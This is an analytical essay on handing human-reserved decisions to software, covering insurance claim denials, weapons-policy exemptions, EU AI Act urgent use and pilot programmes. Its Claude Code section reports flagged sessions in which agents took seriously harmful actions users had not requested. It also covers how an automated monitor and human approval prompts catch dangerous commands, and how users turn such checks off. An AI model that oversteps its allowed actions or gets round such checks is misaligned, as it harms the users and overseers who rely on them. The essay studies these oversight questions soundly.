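Bulk approval can be defensible. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor could decide that once and let software apply her decision to ten thousand claims. Reading each file would add little if no patient's notes could change the answer. But Cigna's own terms require a medical director to evaluate whether care is necessary, which is why Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, Courthouse News reports.

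The ruling was a partial win for the patients, as Drozd accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal dated 13 August 2026, but it does not seem to have ended the case. In the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, the two sides say that they are still exchanging evidence, that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and that they plan to share witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' approvals were adequate.

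### Permission prompts in Claude Code

A very short review suggests that the reviewer is missing errors, but it doesn't show how many. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, provides much better data on this. Its maker, Anthropic, originally had it ask for permission before every command and file change.

Users approved 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent and described the problem as "approval fatigue". These figures do not prove that anyone was careless, since most commands are probably safe.

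Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task, so they were willing to say no. A plan is easier to reject than a command because a developer can dislike its design or priorities even if it is safe. Some of the gap in rejection rates would therefore exist even among attentive users. But users also see a plan once, at a natural pause, while they get dozens of prompts to approve commands in the middle of other work.

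Anthropic then tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. During each session, Anthropic changed the wording of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no actual effect. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which uses an AI model to assess each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

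Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The full results follow from those figures:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than with the check alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people too.

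The testers also stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habit would produce this decline, but some of it may have another cause, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it works without interruption. The company says that business users who adopted the automated check completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. Developers protecting their own work might well stop more than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do far better to reach 89 per cent, so the direction of the result is probably right.

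The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Some evidence suggests that the actual check is more selective. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, about one session in ten included a blocked action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

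### From an option to the default

Many users had largely given up on approving commands before Anthropic changed anything. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any action. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program, for example, has this effect because the agent can write the program itself. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

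Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A developer is entitled to do this on her own computer, where it counts as deliberate delegation. If her employer's policy says that a person must approve every command, doing the same removes the employer's safeguard while the policy stays in force.

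Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, in March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on one business plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing prompts as "purposefully conservative" and presented the new mode as safer than switching off the checks. It recommended using auto mode in isolated environments where mistakes could do limited damage.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans began in that mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another. Large organisations still had to switch it on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, extending the change to people who use Claude for work other than programming.

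In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. Users can switch back to manual prompts at any time, but those who don't now delegate approvals that they would have had to give themselves in July.

Anthropic also changed what it compared auto mode with, from having no checks in March to how people handled permission prompts in August. People's poor performance on those prompts became a reason to stop asking them.

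### If the machine is the better checker

On these figures, Anthropic's decision looks like an improvement. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the study, the testers would let through 864 and the automated check 110. If a command deletes a developer's database, it doesn't help her that she approved it personally. An unreliable human check can even be worse than none if colleagues trust it and skip other precautions.

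Removing routine prompts may also let people use their attention better. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they apparently kept watching. This, together with the 39 per cent of plans that users rejected, suggests that people can keep real authority over a task after they stop approving each command.

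People make similar arguments about much graver decisions. One of the Israeli officers said he trusted the machine more than soldiers who were grieving after 7 October, because it "did it coldly". People under pressure can be vengeful or exhausted, so anyone who defends a human check has to compare the machine with people in that state as well as at their best.

But the study measured people who were clicking through prompts. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it cannot simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Lawmakers who reserve a decision for humans presumably expect that kind of careful review. If Cigna gave its doctors ten minutes for each claim, they might perform very differently from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. But the 300,000 claims would then take 50,000 hours. If an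 insurer will never pay for those hours, its real choice is between letting software decide alone and having doctors sign the software's decisions without careful review.

Accuracy is also only one reason for reserving a decision. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay may want somebody who can explain the refusal, reconsider it and answer for it in court. A more accurate program doesn't provide that person, and neither does a doctor who approved the refusal in 1.2 seconds, since she knows only what the software showed her about the case. Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation involves assigning responsibility as well as tasks. An organisation that is going to rely on software anyway would be more honest if it said so and named an executive who answers for the software's errors, rather than collecting signatures from people who have no time to read the cases.

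The permission prompts are easier to hand over to AI than reserved decisions are. Experts largely agree on which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic could plant some and count how many each reviewer stopped. Developers can also undo many of an agent's mistakes, and they bear much of the harm from the rest. When an officer approves a strike, it harms people who had no part in the decision, and nobody can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions need stricter controls.

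Some reserved decisions also have no agreed answer against which to score a machine. Software might be better than a tired analyst at checking whether a phone still belongs to the man the army suspects. But deciding whether his death would justify the expected deaths of his neighbours requires moral and legal judgement, and a high score on the first task is no evidence of competence at the second. An army could use software to catch factual errors and leave its officers more time for that judgement. It could also use the time saved to approve more targets, as the sources in Gaza say their superiors demanded.

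Handing approval to a machine also creates the job of checking the machine. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Claude Code's users face a small version of this problem. A developer who no longer sees each command has fewer chances to notice that the automated check has started missing things, so she depends on Anthropic to keep measuring how well it works and to publish the result if it gets worse.

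## Exceptions for emergencies and speed

Some decisions leave no time for approval. A missile may hit a ship before an officer has finished reading the alert, and a kidnapper may leave a railway station before a judge has read the police's request. Rules that reserve decisions for humans therefore often make an exception for urgent cases. The exception may let a machine act without approval, or let officials use a machine before anyone has assessed it. If events speed up, the exception covers more cases, even though its wording has not changed.

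### How an exception grows

Suppose a country's air defence rules require an officer to approve every interception unless she has too little time to decide. She needs six minutes to assess a target. If the time available is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes, she has less than six minutes in 10 per cent of cases, and software decides those. Faster missiles then cut the maximum to 12 minutes, and software decides 50 per cent of cases. The officer is as competent as before, and every use of the exception complies with the rule.

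If the times available are evenly spread, the exception's share of cases is the time the officer needs divided by the longest time available. An organisation can therefore widen the exception by accident. If staff cuts leave her watching two screens and she needs 12 minutes for each target, the share in the original case doubles to 20 per cent. Better tools can narrow the exception. If software gathers the radar tracks for her and she needs only three minutes, the share in the faster conflict falls from 50 per cent to 25. Sensors that detect targets earlier would also narrow it, by lengthening the time available.

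Rivals can shorten each other's time to decide. Suppose two hostile countries have the same rule, and software replies almost at once while officers take six minutes. The more often one side replies by software, the sooner the other faces its next decision. Assume for simplicity that the effect is proportional: if software makes 30 per cent of one side's decisions, the other side's longest window shrinks by 30 per cent. Each side then applies its exception to the shorter window, which shortens its rival's window again. The table shows the share of decisions that each side leaves to software.

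| Round | Longest window is 60 minutes at the start | Longest window is 20 minutes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 11% | 63% |
| 5 | 11% | 81% |
| 6 | 11% | 100% |

The slower rivalry settles with software making about 11 per cent of decisions, but the faster one ends with software making all of them. The outcome changes at a starting window of 24 minutes, four times the six minutes an officer needs. If L is the starting window in minutes and s is the share of decisions left to software, the process can settle only where s(1−s) = 6/L. Because s(1−s) is never more than a quarter, the process cannot settle if L is below 24.

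Real conflicts are messier than this, and the time to decide can shrink only so far, since faster software does not make a missile fly faster. But in the model, both sides end up with full automation even though neither wants it. Returning to human officers unilaterally is also unattractive, because at first it would give only the rival more time to decide.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, deals with speed in several places. It neither requires a human in the loop nor bans autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

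The current categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 version of the directive. They depend on what the operator does, and sophisticated technology does not by itself move a weapon from one to another:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
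- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This corresponds to a human on the loop.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general type, such as any tank of a certain model. But software may find the targets, alert the operator to them, rank them and time the shot. If combat speeds up until she has only seconds to confirm each suggestion, as officers reportedly did in Gaza, the weapon arguably still counts as semi-autonomous, even though she has lost most of her real authority.

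The directive's standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment applies to every category of weapon. A 2018 US government white paper explained that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must still judge the surroundings and choose to use the weapon, but the weapon may then act by itself.

A ship's captain might study the radar picture and switch on an automatic gun for an hour while she expects an attack. Her judgment plausibly covers every shot the gun fires in that hour. It is much harder to say the same of a commander who sends a drone to search a province for a week. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

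The word "appropriate" can itself work as an exception for speed. A commander who normally reviews each target for ten minutes could reasonably consider ten seconds appropriate in a faster fight, without anyone having to invoke an exception or change the standard.

The directive also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, except for certain uses. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs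 a new senior review.

In 2019, nearly seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed this review. That could mean that the United States was not building the weapons that most needed scrutiny, or that the exemptions were wide enough to cover what it was building. Later statements do not show which explanation is right. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for particular weapons. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these go to its defence committees.

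### The exemptions of 2012 and 2023

A weapon exempt from the senior review must still meet the standard of human judgment and pass ordinary testing and approval. But it avoids the most demanding check in the directive, so the scope of the exemptions matters.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original directive, exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed sites and crewed platforms, such as ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defenders can deal with at once. The 2023 version widened the exemption:

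| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with people | Exempt for local defence | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere and linked by a network |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Also exempt if the defence is networked |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Objects only |
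| Operator able to intervene | Required | Required |

Both versions also exempt semi-autonomous weapons, as well as autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

There are good reasons to allow networked defence. If one ship's radar detects a missile before another's does, sharing the track gives both crews more time. But the operator may then be supervising a weapon on another ship, using a combined picture whose sources she cannot check.

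The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is a bigger change than it looks because it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Suppose a patrol boat approaches an American drone vessel slowly enough to give an operator twenty minutes to decide. An autonomous weapon built to defend the drone would be exempt from the senior review as long as an operator supervised it and it targeted only objects, even though there is no emergency and nobody aboard the drone to protect. The department could justify arming drones on the grounds that they often work far from help and that enemies would easily destroy or capture undefended ones, but that wouldn't explain why the weapons need less scrutiny.

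This exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles also becomes more important as the military buys more drones, because it could apply to a much larger part of the force than it did in 2023. The Pentagon plans a new headquarters for drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission includes building uncrewed forces quickly and at scale.

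The 2023 version tightened other parts of the directive by adding a geographic limit on attacks, where the 2012 text had mentioned only time, and by requiring the senior reviewers to consider risks to non-targets. It dropped a sentence that had barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact with the operator. Losing contact has the same effect as running out of time, because the operator can't answer. But the new text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review only if they have no mode intended to work autonomously, so a drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed would presumably still need the review, unless another exemption applied.

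The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. This is fair for the standard of human judgment, which has the same wording in both versions, but it omits that more weapons could now skip the senior review. Still, the department changed the text openly, and anyone could compare the two versions.

Neither version of the directive applies to cyber weapons, which can act in milliseconds and are the weapons a person is least likely to keep up with.

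### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The review takes place before development and before fielding, so a waiver saves time in procurement and has little to do with how long an operator has before a missile arrives. A weapon that gives its operator an hour to decide could qualify if troops needed it soon.

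The directive does not define "urgent", limit the waiver to particular weapons, targets or places, or set an end date for it. The standard of human judgment, the general testing requirements and the law of war still apply under the waiver. The 2012 version expressly exempted the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version omits that exemption but requires a legal review in a separate section to which the waiver does not apply, so the omission may change little.

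Pentagon leaders have signaled that they regard delay as a danger in itself. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Neither statement was about the waiver, and enemy drones are a real and quickly changing threat. But an official who accepts this reasoning could find an urgent need for almost any useful weapon.

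The defence act for 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department doesn't have to tell Congress if it extends the waiver. It could announce a six-month waiver in January 2027 and keep it until 2030 without sending another notice. Waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports either.

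### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The stated aims were to account for rapidly changing AI and to ensure deliberate adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

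The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop the standard of human judgment, and it does not mention the exemptions. It calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also for testing rigorously and keeping commanders accountable. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop could satisfy that definition without the human approving any attack in advance.

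Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a former Marine, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth, questioning whether the department could analyse the risks properly in 90 days. He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). An enemy could provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured a narrower revision that would update the directive's definitions.

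It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline, so outsiders cannot be sure what, if anything, has changed. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this notice does not make the text public. An early House draft of the 2027 defence bill would allow a year for an update and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft proposes more detailed safeguards.

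If the department published a new directive, it would be amending the rules openly. The effect could still be hard to see if the directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and expanded the exemptions, as the 2023 version did. The yearly reviews could make such changes easier to notice by counting the weapons each exemption covers.

### Urgent use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows for urgent cases, but an outside authority makes the final decision. The Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. Member states may permit it only to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

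In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. Suppose a child disappears at 2 p.m., a judge needs three hours to answer, and the suspected kidnapper's train leaves at 3 p.m. Police can switch on the station's system immediately. If the judge later refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

By the time the data is deleted, the cameras may have scanned 100,000 faces and officers may have stopped the wrong man, and deletion cannot undo either. The Act reduces this risk by forbidding any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it rests solely on the system's output. But if a hurried officer glances at a match and agrees with it, the decision formally no longer rests on the output alone.

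This exception can also grow as technology improves. If facial recognition finds people within minutes, police will lose more by waiting three hours for a judge, and they can describe more cases as urgent. Governments can counter this by speeding up human approval. If a duty judge answered by telephone in fifteen minutes, police would have to act before getting approval in far fewer cases.

Once the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, these systems must normally pass an assessment before use. Another provision lets a national authority allow a specific system into use earlier for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life, while the assessment continues. In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police or civil protection agencies may use a system without that permission, but they must request it during or after the use "without undue delay". If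 the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

A flood could produce 4,000 emergency calls in an hour, and an agency might use unassessed software to decide which callers get help first. People could die while the agency waited for an assessment. But if the authority later rejected the software, the agency could discard the rankings but could not change where it had already sent ambulances. The provision also has no fixed deadline like the 24 hours for facial recognition, so what counts as "undue delay" is open to dispute. Officials can describe a terrorist threat as urgent for years, whereas a flood ends within days.

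### When a human veto leaves no defence

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting machines act first. Suppose a ship detects an anti-ship missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The crew has 80 seconds before it hits. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, she approves the last one just as that missile strikes, and the earlier interceptors also need time to reach their targets. Requiring her approval would probably get the crew killed, and it is hard to see whose interests it would protect.

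The captain can still have real authority. She decides when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers, and how fast an object must fly before the system treats it as a missile. She makes these decisions before an attack, when she has time to think and to ask whether airliners fly in the area. If different settings would lead to different interceptions, she has considerable influence over the result.

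Machines and hurried people can both make fatal mistakes in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot. A rule limiting automatic fire to objects might not have protected the airmen either, because an aircraft is an object with people inside.

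Speed also matters less in some places than in others. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where sensors have little to confuse, but that people must make lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. After radio intercepts and reports from his own snipers seemed to agree, he authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

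His example shows that human judgment can fail even with excellent information, but not that software would have judged worse. He accepts that AI which flagged contradictions might have helped him. His distinction between open sky and a crowded street is more useful. A fast object descending towards a warship in mid-ocean has few innocent explanations, unlike a man running towards a checkpoint. Both may leave only seconds to decide, so an exception based on speed alone would treat them the same.

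### Limits on target, place and duration

An exception that also limits the target and place can cover only a limited share of decisions. Suppose that 15 per cent of an army's decisions to fire concern objects flying towards its own bases. An exception for only those objects can cover at most 15 per cent of the army's decisions to fire. The officer again needs six minutes, and the time she takes varies in the same way for every kind of target.

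| Time available | Share covered if urgency is enough | Share covered if the target must also be an object approaching a base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 minutes | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0 to 12 minutes | 50% | 7.5% |
| 0 to 6 minutes | 100% | 15% |

Under the limited exception, people keep at least 85 per cent of the decisions, however fast the war becomes. The 2012 exemption from the senior review is similarly limited. It covers only the defence of crewed sites and platforms against particular kinds of attack, and it excludes people as targets. The EU's rule on facial recognition limits the purposes the technology can be used for and sets a deadline for asking a judge for approval. The American waiver for "urgent military need" has no comparable limit.

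Limits can also loosen in practice. Unlike a base, a drone vessel can move, and the area in which its weapons may fire moves with it. If a commander sends the vessel close to an enemy port, a weapon exempted for defence will operate during an attack. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon for other purposes without approval, but they would have to decide whether a drone on an offensive mission was still defending itself.

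Duration is the hardest limit to keep. A captain who expects a missile attack can switch on the automatic mode for an hour. If cheap drones could arrive at any time, she might reasonably leave it on for months. Each attack would still be time-critical, as the exemption requires, but the automatic mode would routinely choose targets instead of her crew.

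## Pilot programmes that become permanent

Like a ship's automatic mode, a pilot programme is an exception to the usual rules, but it has an end date from the start. A government lets AI do something for a year or two that the rules would normally forbid or delay, and promises to study the results before going further. This is a sensible way to learn, but a trial can continue after it has served its purpose without anyone having decided that AI should keep doing the task.

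Suppose a city's rules require a caseworker to decide every request for emergency rent support. The housing office has ten caseworkers, and the council lets it test software that decides half the requests for one year. Because this is only a trial, the council doesn't ask for the full assessment that a permanent system would need.

In the fourth month two caseworkers leave, and the manager spends their salaries on a bigger software licence. In the eighth month applications surge, and she sends all of them to the software. From then on the office has no new caseworker decisions to compare with the software's, and the remaining caseworkers get out of practice. When the year is up, stopping would mean hiring two people and working through a backlog. The burden of making a case has shifted from those who wanted the software to those who want to end the trial, who now have to explain who will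 do the work.

The test of success has changed too. The council wanted to know whether software should decide these requests at all, which depends on how its decisions compare with a caseworker's and whether families can get a wrong one corrected. A year later the manager reports that the software answered 98 per cent of requests within two days and rarely broke down. Software that wrongly refuses one family in ten could produce the same figures. (Claude Code's auto mode went from optional preview to default in five months, but Anthropic did at least compare it with the people whose approvals it replaced.)

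Whether a pilot becomes permanent depends heavily on what happens when its results are unclear. Suppose each year of testing has a 20 per cent chance of showing that a system clearly works, a 10 per cent chance of showing that it clearly fails, and a 70 per cent chance of showing neither. The same system becomes permanent one time in five if unclear results end the trial, but two times in three if they lead to another year of testing, in which case a verdict takes more than three years on average.

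### France's video surveillance trial

France has spent three years extending a trial whose results are unclear. For the 2024 Olympics, Parliament allowed software to analyse live video from security cameras and drones and alert an operator to eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned object, an intruder in a closed area or a dangerously dense crowd. A person decides whether to send anyone, and the law forbids basing a prosecution or any decision about an individual on the software alone.

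Alerts still influence what the operators look at. France's national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the trial's official evaluation committee. France's rights ombudsman asked the committee how much freedom operators really have once an alert arrives.

The other safeguards were strict. *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, lists a ban on facial recognition, state control over which software the users could test, permits of one month at a time, and inspections by the data protection regulator, the CNIL. It also reports that police, transport companies and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times, on about 800 cameras, at a cost of about €0.9 million. The software was fairly good at spotting intruders, people going the wrong way and dense crowds, uneven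 on abandoned objects, and very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen.

The alerts led the Paris police to intervene once and SNCF seven times, at a cost of more than €110,000 per intervention. However, a useful alert may only require an operator to look at a screen and rule out a problem. The Games were also an odd place to test the software, because so many officers were on the streets that the police needed it less than usual.

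The senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, and recommended extending the trial. They praised it as a real experiment and wanted any permanent system to depend on proof that it worked and did not infringe civil liberties. All the organisations that had used the software wanted to keep it or at least continue the trial.

I think the senators had a fair argument for one more round of the trial, in ordinary places with ordinary staffing. But Parliament had not decided in advance what would count as failure. The evaluation committee settled its protocol on 25 July 2024, more than a year after the law and one day before the opening ceremony. The protocol listed what to measure, including false alarms and interventions. The committee regarded the choice between ending the trial, extending it and making it permanent as political.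 In its conclusions, it raised a few questions about the effects of stopping and more than ten about how to run the system if it continued, such as how to train operators and whether to reduce the paperwork.

Parliament then returned to the matter several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | A law on the 2024 Games allows the trial until 31 March 2025 |
| 31 March 2025 | The trial expires |
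| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council rejects an extension |
| 20 March 2026 | A law on the 2030 Winter Games revives the trial until 31 December 2027 |
| June 2026 | A parliamentary committee deletes a further extension from a security bill |
| July 2026 | The lower house restores the extension at the government's request |
| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds most of the resulting law |

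The Council rejected the 2025 extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another law. The March 2026 extension was also an odd fit, since it was part of a law on the 2030 Games but ended more than two years before them.

In June 2026, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement N°CL513*, persuaded a committee of the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, to remove the trial's next extension. They argued that many uses did not yet work and that the software had mistaken street furniture and homeless people for abandoned luggage. The government replied in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) that it would learn more by testing the technology more often and in more varied settings. That amendment restored the extension and widened the trial beyond sports and cultural events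 to political summits and to buildings or sites the interior minister chooses. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council approved most of the law.

The trial now runs until the end of 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), permits for some sites can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, which could make the surveillance almost permanent in practice. The group calls this a strategy of small steps. In 2019, the CNIL had warned that using trials to accustom people to intrusive surveillance would be unethical.

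In a separate bill, the Assemblée nationale voted at first reading for a trial of similar software against shoplifting, to run until the end of 2027, but an attempt to add shops to the 2026 security law failed in the joint committee of the two houses. Parliament voted openly on each extension, so the rules were amended rather than eroded. The original end date took effect for almost a year but did not lead to a final decision.

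### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

The WISeR model, a trial in the American public health insurance programme Medicare, gives AI a part in the decision itself. The health policy group KFF explains in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) that private insurers routinely require prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, but traditional Medicare rarely did. WISeR introduced the requirement on 1 January 2026 in six states for services such as steroid injections, nerve stimulators and some back surgery. The trial will continue until 31 December 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

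In WISeR, technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. CMS's payment rules require a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and CMS can withhold payment from a company or dismiss it for inaccurate decisions. The clinician requirement does not cover approvals, so software could approve a request by itself.

The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) describes about 1,000 pages from an earlier release, which include reports of widespread delays and harm to patients. After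 the October release, Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026) called for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

Federal officials argue that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Complaints and warning letters do not measure how often the companies decide wrongly. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

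In October, the medical journal JAMA published better evidence, a comparison by Neprash and Barnett of the six states with other states. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent over the first six months, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Untargeted services did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that the data also cover people outside Medicare, and that the targeted services are generally of low value, though some patients might benefit from them.

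WISeR seems to reduce the use of these services, as CMS wanted. But the study compares states that have AI-assisted prior authorisation with states that mostly have no prior authorisation for these services, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of making doctors ask permission. Human reviewers might have reduced use too. To find out whether AI should do this task, CMS would need a third group of states where people reviewed the requests without AI.

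The way CMS pays the companies makes savings an even less reliable test. Their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, and they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But an appeal is possible only if the provider performs the service anyway and submits a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026). Suppose a company wrongly refuses 20 patients, and 15 go without treatment while the other five are treated and win their appeals. The company loses the payment for those five cases, and the other 15 wrong refusals count as savings.

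H.R. 6361, a bill introduced in December 2025, would end WISeR early and bar similar trials in traditional Medicare. An opinion piece in the trade publication HIT Consultant supports careful trials but calls for a commitment to change or stop any that restrict necessary care, even if they save money. The law already sets a similar rule, under which CMS must change or end a trial unless it expects the trial to save money without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending.

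### Utah's prescription renewals and the federal exemption

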